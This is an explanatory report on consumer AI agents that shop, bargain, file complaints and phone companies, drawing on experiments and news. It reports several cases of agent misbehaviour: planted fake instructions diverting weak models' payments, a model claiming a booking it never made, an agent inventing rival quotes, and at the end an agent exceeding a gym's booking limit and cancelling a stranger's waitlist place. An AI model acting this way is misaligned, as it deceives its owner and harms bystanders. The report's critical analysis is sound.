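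People are less willing to use an agent the closer it gets to their money. Visa Acceptance Solutions' *The Agentic Commerce Deep Dive* (2026) found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, and 51% would let it manage a loyalty programme, but fewer than four in ten would give it access to their saved details. The main report in the same series, PYMNTS Intelligence's *The AI-Powered Shopper Has Arrived* (2026), draws on 5,841 consumers in the US, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Visa, which has an obvious interest in how agents pay, commissioned the report. The research firm Forrester also found a gap between what sellers of shopping agents promise and what adults in the US, UK and Canada would allow. These findings are consistent with the Comet study, where some users let the agent fill the cart and then checked out themselves.

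These answers should not be combined with the much larger numbers for AI use in general, because someone who asks ChatGPT which vacuum cleaner to buy has not given it any power to act for them. Nearly half of the online shoppers in Visa's report had used AI to research their latest purchase, and PYMNTS Intelligence's *Beyond the Try* (2026) found that 49% of US adults had used a conversational assistant by December 2025.

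People may give an agent more power as they get used to it. In interviews for *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a small study about household energy, every participant initially preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more freedom once it had earned their trust. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, describes consumers as handing over control "one key at a time", with experience of AI helping to predict who is ready first. If that is right, early figures on what people permit will soon be out of date, and the most permissive owners will be those who have not yet had an agent fail them.

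### Returns, appointments and a $30,000 ticket

Usage percentages may not show whether people would have done a task without an agent. Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco with 11-year-old twins, used to give up on returning things she bought online. She now uses Wajo's agent, Fo, to handle her returns to the online marketplaces Poshmark and Etsy, and she said in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* (November 2026) that she got $250 back. Fo also booked an appointment with her electricity company, which she said saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes.

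At $30 an hour, 40 minutes is worth $20, so the returns were the more valuable errand by far. Without the agent, Roszak would still have had to call the electricity company, but she used to let returns go because they were annoying. The agent made them worth doing by removing the friction, meaning the time and effort they would have taken. The sellers, some of whom are individuals selling their own clothes or crafts, had to pay refunds they would otherwise have avoided. That is fair if Roszak was entitled to the money, but a seller whose prices assume that many buyers won't bother with returns could end up paying more in refunds than expected.

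One satisfied customer can't show how often returns go this well. Another CBS News report describes a man named Heyneman whose agent got him a place at an annual gathering of powerful people for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. The agent came from Tasklet, a company that sells agents to automate business tasks. Its founder, Andrew Lee, said such problems can arise when an owner's instructions conflict. Lee thinks agents are perfectly capable of shopping but advises people not to use them for it, because they are hard to trust and he likes to control where his own money goes. His advice is closer to how Comet's users behave than to how agents are advertised.

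To find purchases worth returning, an agent also needs private information, including what its owner has bought and probably their email. Bisaha (2026) notes in *AI agents can save you money* that getting the most out of an agent means giving up more privacy to technology companies with a mixed record on personal data.

### Advertised and measured uses

*8 seriously annoying tasks you can hand off to an AI agent* (Knutsson, October 2026) suggested having agents from OpenAI, Meta and Google watch flight prices, sort email and keep track of deadlines. Sorting email is a fairly common use. Email made up 5.7% of Comet requests. About half of those involved a search, nearly a third involved deleting messages or unsubscribing, and fewer than one in ten had the agent send anything. Calendars, though a standard example, accounted for a surprisingly small share of all requests, less than 1%. Watching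 a flight price for a week requires an agent that runs on a schedule, so a study of an assistant that waits for requests could hardly measure it.

The same is true of several errands in the Muse and Gemini launches. Comet worked through a browser, and the study has no category for phone calls, selling a car or bargaining over a bill, so it can't show how many people would have an agent do these things or ring a garage. Coursework was one of the largest uses of Comet, but a company would understandably rather advertise help with a dinner party menu.

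In 2025, Comet's early users often asked it to search for travel options but rarely to book them. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and Muse and Gemini can now use built-in payment services, so the share of bookings may well have risen.

There isn't even an old figure for complaints. The study's task list has no entry for complaints or refunds. Returns like Roszak's would probably fall under "manage orders", which made up at most about half a percent of all requests. A complaint sent by email would be counted with other emails. Codex's "household administration" label is too broad to help. Counting the complaints that companies and ombudsmen receive wouldn't show how many came from agents either, because a letter that a person wrote with a chatbot and sent themselves can look exactly like one that an agent wrote and sent.

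## Agents that buy and bargain: a car purchase and two market experiments

Most of Comet's users made the final payment themselves. In January 2026 the programmer AJ Stuyvenberg went much further and had an agent running on OpenClaw haggle with several dealers by email over a car. Willison cited the purchase that month as an example of how much people were getting out of these agents by "throwing caution to the wind".

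### Three days of emails to car dealers

Stuyvenberg told the agent to look up fair prices on Reddit, contact eight to ten local dealerships, collect quotes and play the dealers against each other, according to a second-hand account, *You Could Use AI to Negotiate Your Next Car Purchase*. The agent filled in the contact forms on the dealers' websites. When a dealer emailed back, it replied with a competitor's quote. Some dealers tried to call or text instead, and Stuyvenberg and the agent steered them back to email. Stuyvenberg had a deal three days later and didn't go to a showroom until it was time to sign the papers.

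He reportedly saved more than $4,200, but the account does not include the price of the car or what he would otherwise have paid. If the saving was measured from the sticker price, a patient human buyer might have got part of it too.

Showing each dealer a rival's quote is an old tactic, and ordinary emails were enough to carry it out. The agent's main advantage was that it kept sending them. A person writing each email might have stopped after three or four dealers. If ten dealers sent quotes, nine spent time on a sale they didn't get.

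Buyers can also pay CarEdge, a company that helps people buy cars, $40 a month for a negotiating agent with its own email address and phone number. CarEdge's chief executive, Zach Shefska, said in Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025) that it had helped more than 2,000 paying customers and saved people thousands of dollars. Those are the company's own claims, and again it is unclear what the savings are measured against.

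### Project Deal: the same goods in four markets

It is hard to judge an agent's bargaining from one car purchase, because nobody knows what a different agent would have paid. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) addressed this by running the same market four times. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee's answers became their agent's standing instructions. Each employee had a $100 budget, and the agents posted offers and haggled on Slack, the company's chat system. The agents couldn't ask their owners for advice or approval along the way.

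Only one of the four markets was real. The agents in it made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One man's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, represented everyone in the real market and one of the others. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees didn't know about this difference. After the trading, they rated their results from all four markets, still without knowing which model had represented them.

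| | Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price of a broken folding bike | $65 | $38 |
| Sale price of a lab-grown ruby | $65 | $35 |
| Average fairness rating of deals (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05 | 4.06 |
| People who preferred this model's results, out of 28 who had each model once | 17 | 11 |

The bike and the ruby are extreme cases. On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic notes that the price figures could overstate the advantage if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

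The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. The 17 to 11 split and the slightly higher satisfaction with Opus's deals could easily be chance. With only 28 people, the study could have missed a modest preference. The employees may also have cared more about which things they got than about two or three dollars. But an ordinary owner has even less chance of spotting a bad deal, because they see only one result, while the employees could compare four.

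Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers told to do so got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After accounting for the asking price, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. Telling a weak model to be tough probably won't make up for its weakness.

Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service. They were friendly colleagues trading with money the company had given them. Car dealers have more to gain from bargaining hard than a colleague selling unwanted belongings.

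### Magentic Marketplace: the first offer usually wins

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, simulated a market where the sellers were businesses. Customers wanted a Mexican meal or a building contractor. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched a list, sent messages, received offers and paid for one.

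Each purchase got a score:

utility = value × fit − price

The value was twice the average price of what the customer wanted. Fit was 1 if the purchase included everything requested and 0 if anything was missing. If a meal cost $20 on average, its value was $40. An agent that paid $18 for the right meal scored 22, and one that paid $18 for a meal at a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating scored −18.

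The stronger models did well when the search returned the three best matches, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. With an ordinary search, most of the commercial models still did better than a customer who picked the cheapest matching menu without checking for things like parking.

But every model strongly favoured the first offer. The agents accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely took the third. In its least biased result, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Taking the first of three equally good offers does no harm, but an agent that stops there can't find out whether the next one is better. If many customers use such agents, a restaurant gains more from answering quickly than from cooking better food or charging less.

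The agents already had instructions to look for the lowest price, so an owner can't assume that asking for it is enough. Stuyvenberg was more specific and asked for quotes from eight to ten dealers. It would be worth testing whether requiring a minimum number of quotes removes the bias.

Customers also did worse when they had more choice. As the search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and still didn't do better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that extra conversations fill the context window and bring in more early offers from unsuitable businesses, which the agents accept too quickly.

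Some of the simulated businesses cheated by inventing awards, making up reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or putting fake instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, and GPT-4.1 resisted most of it. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and fake instructions often led them to send every payment to the cheating business. An agent's resistance to sales pressure therefore depends a great deal on the model, despite the argument in the account of Stuyvenberg's purchase that a dealer's pressure doesn't work on software.

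There appears to be no published rerun of this experiment on the models of late 2026, but related work suggests that the problem with first offers hasn't gone away. In a different kind of trading experiment, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer influenced agents on both sides of the market. Sellers' agents, for example, set their opening price close to a buyer's first bid, although the rules didn't require it.

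### How often agents get an order right

An agent that negotiates a good price still has to buy the right thing, which is now routine on simple pages. *FP-Agent* (2026) had several agents book a flight and use a shop on purpose-built web pages. All of them finished, typically within three minutes.

Real shops are harder for agents. In *ShopGym* (2026), GPT-5 completed 73% of its tasks on three real shops. It found an exact product every time, but completed 60% of the tasks with many steps and 44% of the tasks that involved looking up the returns policy. An agent that misreads the returns policy could buy something its owner can't send back.

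*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested eight models that anyone can download, in 100 shopping trials each. The best model ended with exactly the right cart in 57% of trials and the worst in 30%. One model tended to buy too much, and another often ran out of turns before it had done enough.

Success also depends on the request. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), the highest success rate was 91% when the shopper clearly described a single item, but 76% when the request had several aims. A family's weekly grocery order is more like the second kind.

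People don't do well on very long errands either. *CAP* (2026) set tasks that ran across 2 to 14 websites and counted a success only if every detail was right. Manus, the best commercial agent, succeeded 8% of the time, Comet 6% and people 10%. On average, Comet completed more of the work than people did. These figures are best treated as a low estimate for today's products, since GPT-5 dates from 2025 and both ShopGym and CAP came out before Muse and Dots.

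Success rates don't measure the harm a failure does, which can range from a few lost minutes to thousands of lost dollars. In one conversation in *T1-Bench* (2026), a simulated customer asked a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to book a $359.63 flight. The model replied that it was booking the flight but never called the booking tool. A second model graded the conversation five out of five. For a real customer, the mistake would do no harm until they got to the airport, or had to buy a more expensive ticket the week before. An owner is safer checking for the airline's confirmation than relying on the agent's.

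A wrong total can be worse. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a simulated airline's service agent that quoted $1,197 for three business-class passengers, which was the price for one. The correct total was $3,591, and the customer had asked to keep the extra cost below $1,000. The seller's agent made this error, but a buyer's agent that accepted the quote without checking the total would have passed the error on to its owner.

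Hotels can also charge more than the rate on the page. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) gives the example of a resort booking that exceeds the owner's budget this way, and argues that a dispute may then depend on what the website showed the agent. It also notes that in March 2026 one large AI assistant scaled back purchases inside its chat and sent buyers to the shop's own checkout. This lets the owner check the price before paying, but it also brings back some of the work of buying.

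### Who gains when both sides have an agent

Car buying shows why everyone might want an agent that negotiates skillfully. Most people buy a car every few years from someone who sells more than a hundred a year, which puts them at a disadvantage. An agent that has read about fair prices and doesn't get tired reduces that disadvantage, and Stuyvenberg's purchase is a plausible example.

If the dealer has an equally good agent, the buyer's advantage on price should mostly disappear, because the dealer loses whatever the buyer saves. Both sides can still gain by saving time and by making deals they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. In Project Deal, someone even bought a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The most reliable benefit of using agents may therefore be easier trade.

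The side with the better model tends to get more of the money. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, although the items in the two groups may have differed. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger models bargained better, and that the seller's choice of model affected the result more than the buyer's, which puts shoppers at a disadvantage. However, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its results, so paying for a bigger model doesn't guarantee a better deal.

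A stronger model may not be worth its price on small purchases. At the November prices used earlier, an errand cost about $2 on Claude Opus 5.5 and 5 cents on a small model. If bargaining for a $20 item took as much work as an errand, and the stronger model saved the buyer $2.45 as in Project Deal, the buyer would be about 50 cents better off after the extra model cost. For a car, an extra $2, or even $20, would hardly matter. Ordinary buyers can therefore afford a strong model for large purchases, provided they know which model is acting for them.

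Businesses can also gain an advantage by training an agent for one kind of sale and using it thousands of times. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example in which three buyers' agents opened with bids of about $10 for an item listed at $34.99. An untrained seller's agent pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid and got 1.5% of the available gain. After training, the agent held out for the list price with all three, saw which buyer raised its bid most, and pushed that buyer up to $32.50, getting 84.7% of the gain. This is a single example, and probably a favorable one, but a dealership has much more reason to pay for such training than someone who buys a car every six years.

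Sellers can also change what they show to agents. *Toolflation* (2026) put recent models in charge of selling software tools to other agents. Claude Opus 5 rewrote its product description in 98% of its turns, GPT-5.6 Sol in 82% and Grok 4.6 in 100%. Rewriting a description isn't necessarily dishonest, but buyers' agents will face constantly changing sales text tailored to them. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) makes a related point about prices. Even if an agent always picks the best deal from the offers it is given, its owner can still lose out if sellers respond by changing those offers.

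Competition between sellers probably protects a buyer more than a clever agent does. In the MERIT experiments, prices were higher and agreements rarer when there was only one seller. Stuyvenberg's agent could always write to another dealer, but an agent haggling with the only internet provider in town has no rival quote to send.

Shefska told PYMNTS that dealers are already investing in their own agents, chatbots that follow up with customers at all hours (*Agentic AI Rewrites the Auto Buying Playbook From Lot to Bot*). These chatbots can also lose the seller money. One at BMW Toronto offered to buy back a man's car for the amount he still owed on it. The dealership then called the offer a mistake and made one about $7,000 lower, according to CarPro's *Quick Shifts July 23 2026* (2026). It honoured the original offer after press attention, as Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot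 Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026) reports, and now leaves such offers to its human staff.

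## Complaints and refunds: an insurance dispute and the ombudsmen

An OpenClaw agent sent an insurance company a challenge that the agent's owner had not intended. The owner, who posts on X as Hormold, wrote that the agent had "accidentally started a fight with Lemonade Insurance" because it misinterpreted Hormold's response. Hormold thanked the AI and said that, after its email, Lemonade began to reinvestigate the case "instead of instantly rejecting it".

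OpenClaw's *Shoutouts*, a page of praise from users, reproduces the post without a date. The post is three sentences long and appears to be the only first-hand account. It doesn't include the email, the response that the agent misread, the size of the claim or the final result. Later versions sound more certain but add no evidence. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, Li (2026) wrote that the agent had escalated a dispute and that the insurer had reopened an investigation. Li's source was *Is OpenClaw Safe?* (2026), a blog post for the payment card company Privacy.com, in which Ferraro described the dispute as something a user reported. Li does warn that the audit trail is thin.

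The "instant" rejection is doubtful too. Lemonade stated in 2021 that it had never let AI reject claims automatically and never would. The company says its software handles about 40% of claims instantly, and staff deal with any claim it doesn't approve at once. The owner may have meant a quick refusal by an employee, or a refusal that they expected but hadn't yet received. Insurers also normally take a second look when a customer objects, so an email from the owner might have worked just as well.

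If the post is accurate, the agent's mistake helped its owner. But a similar misreading could have led it to accept a low offer or withdraw the claim, and Lemonade would have had no way of knowing that the customer didn't mean it. An approval prompt before each email to the insurer would have given the owner a chance to catch the mistake, though it might also have prevented the good result.

### Chatbot letters at the UK ombudsman

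A UK customer who can't settle a dispute like this with an insurer can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can order the insurer to pay compensation. An investigator first sends both sides an initial assessment. Either side can reject it and ask an ombudsman for a final decision, which takes longer. In February 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator, that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to these initial assessments.

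The 35% estimate comes from early analysis of a small sample, and the ombudsman did not give the sample's size. It covers only responses to assessments, so it is not the share of complaints that AI wrote. People who accept an assessment have little to write, so the long responses probably come mostly from people who dispute it.

"Contributed to" could mean anything from correcting the spelling to writing the whole letter. In March the ombudsman's chief operating officer, Harris (2026), seemed to describe the same finding in stronger terms in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, referring to responses that AI had apparently generated or heavily assisted. Neither document explains how the ombudsman identified AI use. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) lists some common signs, including very formal or legal language, a rigid structure, repeated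 phrases and long sentences, but people with legal training could easily write this way without a chatbot.

The Financial Ombudsman Service found that some AI-assisted submissions were incoherent or far too long, and that some cited laws, regulations and earlier decisions that don't exist. Caseworkers had to spend time checking them. In some types of case, people who relied heavily on AI also took more entrenched positions. This affected how many disputes went to a final decision, though the ombudsman didn't give a number, and led to mistaken complaints about the ombudsman's own service.

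A chatbot may harden someone's position by agreeing with them, although people who are already angry may also be more likely to use one. *Using AI to write complaint letters?* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes a passenger who bought a $25,000 ring in a cruise ship's jewellery shop and regretted it once she got home. She gave Claude the paperwork, a photo and her recollection of the sales conversation. Claude told her that she had overpaid and was a victim of fraud, and advised her to dispute the card payment immediately. Her card company put the charge on hold that night while it investigated.

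Couch-Friedman, a consumer advocate who helps travellers with complaints, considers this ordinary buyer's remorse, which is no basis for breaking a contract. She warns that companies often ignore AI-written letters full of legal threats and may blacklist the customer. But people write to her when they need help, so her cases can't show how often such letters succeed. She also calls the chatbot an "AI agent", although the passenger contacted the card company herself.

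The longest documents the UK ombudsman described came from professionals. Some claims management companies and law firms, which can take up to 30% of any award, used AI to write replies of about 200 pages to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. At two minutes a page, a caseworker would need almost seven hours to read one of these replies, before checking its mistakes. The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk* reports similar trouble at South Africa's financial ombud. Reana Steyn, who runs the scheme, said in EWN's *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa* that the best complaints are often the simplest, with a clear explanation of what happened and emails or account statements as evidence.

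A chatbot can help people write that kind of complaint too. The UK ombudsman said that AI could make the process fairer for people who struggle to express themselves in writing, are vulnerable or face a language barrier. Harris added that it could make a significant difference to some people with neurodevelopmental conditions. A clear account also saves the caseworker time. In *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, Lipson recommends learning one's rights from a reliable source first, giving the chatbot a timeline of events, and checking its text for accuracy, length and tone before sending it. It is probably also wiser to ask for one page of facts than for the strongest possible legal argument.

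For now, the damage seems limited. Financial companies told the UK ombudsman that they too were receiving long complaints with invented facts, and that these slowed their replies. But the ombudsman understood that this was not yet causing the companies significant operational problems.

### Record complaint numbers and their other causes

Chatbots could also increase the number of complaints. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up 23%, or at least 5,600, on a year earlier, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* (2026). The authority said that consumers were using AI more and that some AI-written complaints relied on legal arguments that don't apply in Australia, but it did not say how many of the extra complaints involved AI. *Complaints hit record highs as banking dominates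 case load* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reported that banking and finance drove the latest annual total, which doesn't explain why more people complained.

In New Zealand, Financial Services Complaints Limited (FSCL, 2026) investigated 532 disputes in its 2025/26 reporting year, 49% more than the year before. It named economic hardship and the growing use of AI as causes.

| Type of company | Disputes in 2024/25 | Disputes in 2025/26 |
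|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 95 | 157 |
| Money transfer and other transaction services | 28 | 88 |
| Fund managers | 10 | 47 |
| Insurers | 63 | 64 |
| Financial advisers | 83 | 68 |
| All types, including those not listed | 357 | 532 |

The first three rows account for 159 of the 175 extra disputes. Much of the rise in disputes with fund managers came from people in financial hardship who had trouble withdrawing their retirement savings. Disputes about money transfers often involved scams or wrong account numbers. Lenders' latest figure is close to the 154 disputes they had two years earlier, in 2023/24. If AI were the main cause, disputes with insurers and financial advisers should probably have risen too, because a chatbot can write those complaints just as easily. AI may have helped people in hardship to complain, but the table suggests it wasn't the main reason for the increase.

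Chatbots can also increase the number of complaints just by telling people where to complain. The European Ombudsman (2026), which handles complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 in 2025, up 54% from 2,264. The office believes this was partly because AI tools suggested the office to people looking for help. The number of inquiries it opened rose by only 19%, from 415 to 492. Perhaps chatbots sent many people to the office with complaints it couldn't investigate, or perhaps it didn't have enough staff to open more inquiries.

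Complaints to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service fell while AI-written text was becoming more common. Its quarterly figures (2026) show 68,000 complaints between April and June 2025 and 53,600 in the same months of 2026. The main reason was a sharp drop in complaints about car loans. The total has since started to rise. Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026) gives a total of 110,500 for April to September, which implies about 56,900 between July and September, 23% more than in the same months of 2025. Some of the increase may have come from buy-now-pay-later loans, which the ombudsman began to cover in July 2026.

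The ombudsman expects 273,100 complaints in the financial year 2027/28 (Professional Adviser, *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28*, 2026). At the pace of April to September 2026, it would receive about 221,000 a year.

The share of complaints that succeed may be a better measure of AI's effect than the total number. If chatbots mainly help people with good cases who would otherwise have given up, this share should stay about the same or rise. If they encourage hopeless cases, it should fall. Between April and June 2026, the UK ombudsman found for the consumer in 30% of cases, excluding complaints about commission on car loans. Including those complaints lowers the rate to 26%, so any comparison over time would have to separate types of complaint.

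### Looking for agents that complain unaided

Most of this evidence concerns text that people wrote with a chatbot and sent in themselves. The Financial Ombudsman Service's February submission mentioned a consumer's AI agent only once, as something that might deal directly with a company's chatbot. The Service asked the regulator to clarify who should keep records and how a human could step in. The Australian and South African statements are about AI-generated text, and the European Ombudsman's are about people whom AI tools had directed to its office.

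No complaint body appears to have published a case in which an agent filed a complaint, replied to the assessment and demanded a final decision without its owner's help. The known examples are all owners' own accounts, and none shows an agent pursuing a dispute through several rounds. The agent in the Lemonade post emailed the insurer. Another user quoted on OpenClaw's page wrote that an agent had helped submit health reimbursements, and Megan Roszak's agent got refunds from online sellers.

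Ombudsmen may already be receiving such complaints without knowing it. The UK ombudsman accepts complaints through an online form, and Stuyvenberg's agent filled in the contact forms on car dealers' websites without trouble. The timing of replies might reveal an agent, even though the writing style won't. Few people read a seven-page decision and send a detailed reply within three minutes at four in the morning. A complaint body could search its records for replies like that, although an owner could easily tell an agent to wait until morning before replying.

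The difference between a chatbot and an agent matters most after a refusal. Someone using a chatbot has to paste in the decision and choose whether to go on. An agent told to "get my money back" could reject every assessment, even a fair one, without asking the user. An ombudsman that tries to settle disputes informally could have to issue many more final decisions because of even a modest number of such agents.

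### What happened when representatives had to pay

Charging for complaints is one way to discourage weak ones. In April 2025 the UK's financial ombudsman began charging professional representatives, such as claims management companies. According to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026), each firm's first ten cases in a financial year are free and every further case costs £250. A firm that files 1,000 hopeless complaints would pay £247,500. People who complain for themselves, and relatives and friends who help them, still pay nothing.

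The Financial Ombudsman Service (2025) said it was the first UK ombudsman to do this. It wanted representatives to consider the merits of a case more carefully, because they had been withdrawing or abandoning a large number. The Financial Ombudsman Service later published the number of cases that representatives brought in each quarter:

| Quarter | All representatives | Professionals | Family, friends and others | Representatives' share of all complaints |
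|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 30,800 | Not known | Not known | 45% |
| July to September 2025 | 9,900 | 4,300 | 5,700 | 21% |
| October to December 2025 | 5,500 | 2,100 | 3,400 | 12% |
| January to March 2026 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 9% |
| April to June 2026 | 5,500 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 10% |

Sagar (2025) notes in *FOS complaints drop 37% YOY in financial year Q2* that the fee started in April 2025, so it already applied in the quarter with the 45% share. The table therefore can't show what happened before and after the fee. The fall from 45% to 10% shows at most a delayed effect.

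A second cause was a fall in complaints about the commission that lenders paid to car dealers for arranging loans. The Financial Ombudsman Service says it received far fewer of these after the Financial Conduct Authority let companies pause their handling of them and announced plans for a compensation scheme. The Independent's *Financial ombudsman sees steadier complaint levels after ‘extraordinary demand’* (2026) reports a drop from 14,400 between October and December 2024 to about 400 a year later.

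In the ombudsman's product figures, hire purchase complaints, which include many about car loans, fell from 24,300 in the first quarter of the table to 5,600 in the last. Cases from representatives fell by 25,300 over the same period. If the whole drop in hire purchase complaints had been in cases brought by representatives, it would account for about three-quarters of the fall in their cases. The true share could be lower, because some people complained about their car loans without a representative.

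Family and friends are a useful comparison because they never had to pay the fee. Their cases fell by 35% from July–September 2025 to April–June 2026, while professionals' cases fell by 58%. The fee can't explain the drop in cases from family and friends, but it may explain why the drop in professionals' cases was larger.

Complaints about unaffordable lending provide better evidence of the fee's effect, because professional representatives used to bring many of them and the motor finance pause didn't apply. These complaints fell from 24,900 between July and September 2024, before the fee, to 4,500 in the same months of 2025, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Quarterly complaints data Q2 2025/26* (2025). Professionals also withdrew or abandoned just under a fifth of their cases between April and December 2025, compared with more than a third in the previous financial year. The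 fee probably discouraged weak complaints, though by less than the drop from 45% to 10% suggests.

Charging consumers would not necessarily be a good way to deal with AI-written complaints. A claims company can spread the cost of its failures over many cases, but a person with one good complaint worth £200 would give up if it cost £250 to file. Personal agents could also make the existing fee on claims companies less effective. If an agent files a complaint in its owner's name, the ombudsman would presumably treat it as coming from the consumer and charge nothing. The owner would benefit by keeping the 30% that a claims company might have taken, but there would be no £250 fee to discourage hopeless complaints.

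Complaint bodies have other options. In August 2026 the UK's financial ombudsman announced a new registration stage and powers to dismiss certain cases, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026). Greg Tsuman, a past president of the letting agents' association ARLA Propertymark, wants a rule requiring complainants to disclose any use of AI. In Property Investor Today's *Warning of spike in complex AI complaints* (2026), he argued that tenants can now quickly produce detailed complaints that distract property agents and often contain inaccurate information.

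Lesley Horton of The Property Ombudsman, which handles complaints about letting and estate agents, rejected the idea of making consumers declare their use of AI (The Negotiator, *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*). She said the scheme's codes set standards for property agents rather than consumers, and that legitimate complaints shouldn't face unnecessary barriers. Horton has the better argument, because a declaration wouldn't show whether a complaint was accurate. It could also prejudice the reader against a tenant who used a chatbot because they struggle with written English. A page limit would reduce reading time more directly, without charging anyone.

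### Agents that phone customer service

Customers can also use agents to complain or ask for a better price by phone. A journalist tried this for Business Insider's *I made a voice agent to call my internet provider* (2025), after an internet bill had crept up by about $15 a month. The journalist took about an hour to clone their own voice from a radio interview and give the agent the account details. In a similar experiment with a bank six months earlier, the journalist had to prepare a separate recording of each sentence and play it at the right moment.

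The agent was bossy and impatient, as instructed. In a five-minute call it repeatedly threatened to cancel the service and invented lower prices from rival providers. The employee showed no sign of realising that the caller was a machine. He or she had no better offer and explained that the company didn't match competitors' prices. When the agent asked for a transfer to someone who could help, the journalist ended the call, worried that the agent might get the internet service cancelled.

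Unlike Stuyvenberg's agent, this one made up its rival quotes and delivered them in its owner's voice, so the employee had good reason to think the customer was lying. Even if it had worked, it would have saved about $180 a year. The journalist decided it would be better to call in person and ask politely.

One call in 2025 can't show how well current agents would do. The approach also differs from Google's Gemini, which identifies itself as an AI at the start of a call. In February 2026 an OpenClaw user had an agent phone local businesses and posted the recordings on X as entertainment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenClaw is the viral AI assistant that lives on your device* (2026). The user found them "pretty funny", but the calls took up working time for the people who answered.

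It is unclear how many such calls companies receive. Business Insider quoted Emily Fontaine, IBM's head of venture capital, describing a "surge" in AI voice agents calling customer service and a dramatic increase in call volumes. IBM is an investor in Reality Defender, which sells software for detecting AI-generated voices and helped the journalist set up the agent. Reality Defender's chief customer officer spoke of a "large emerging problem". Patrick Carroll, who runs ValidSoft, another detection company, said that even companies with strong defences were getting more calls.

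They may be right, but all three would benefit if call centres became worried enough to buy detection software. None of them gave a number in the article. They also grouped fraudsters trying to get past security checks with customers who have a genuine question about a bill. A call centre has good reason to block the fraudsters, but software that only detects an artificial voice would block both. It could also shut out a customer who uses a synthetic voice because they can't speak.

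Matt Smallman, a call centre security expert, was more restrained, saying someone could build such an agent as a hobby project and that people in the industry were a bit nervous about the future. Daniel O'Sullivan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, expects companies to accept these callers eventually because customers want to hand over the task. He also thinks companies may get more calls about minor problems as calling becomes easier, and will have to find ways to check for fraud.

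Many companies want to automate their side of the call too. Gartner predicted in 2025 that AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues by 2029 and might cut operating costs by 30%. In a Gartner survey, 85% of customer support leaders were using AI chatbots or interested in them, but only 11% said the investment had mostly or fully met their expectations.

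## An agent removes a stranger from a gym waitlist

In April 2026 an OpenClaw agent in Melbourne cancelled a stranger's place on the waitlist for a gym class, which moved the agent's owner from fourth to third. The person who lost out was another customer, whereas agents that haggled with car dealers or argued with an insurer were dealing with people who worked for those businesses.

ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported the story on 10 August and called it the country's first known autonomous cyber attack. The agent's owner, Andrew Bird, is head of AI at the technology company Affinda, according to Men's Fitness. He had already used OpenClaw to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, according to a BBC report that Sigmalive reprinted as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*.

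### What Bird asked for and what the agent did

Bird asked the agent for a place in one of the gym's busy morning classes. Minutes later it told him it had found a way to book much further ahead than the gym allowed. He was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had tried cancelling the booking of the person in first place and that this had worked: "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already."

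| What Bird asked | What the agent did | What a human assistant would probably have done |
|---|---|---|
| Book a morning class | Booked classes weeks or months beyond the gym's limit | Booked the latest date shown on the website |
| Could it move him up the waitlist? | Cancelled the place of the person at the top | Called the gym and passed on the answer |
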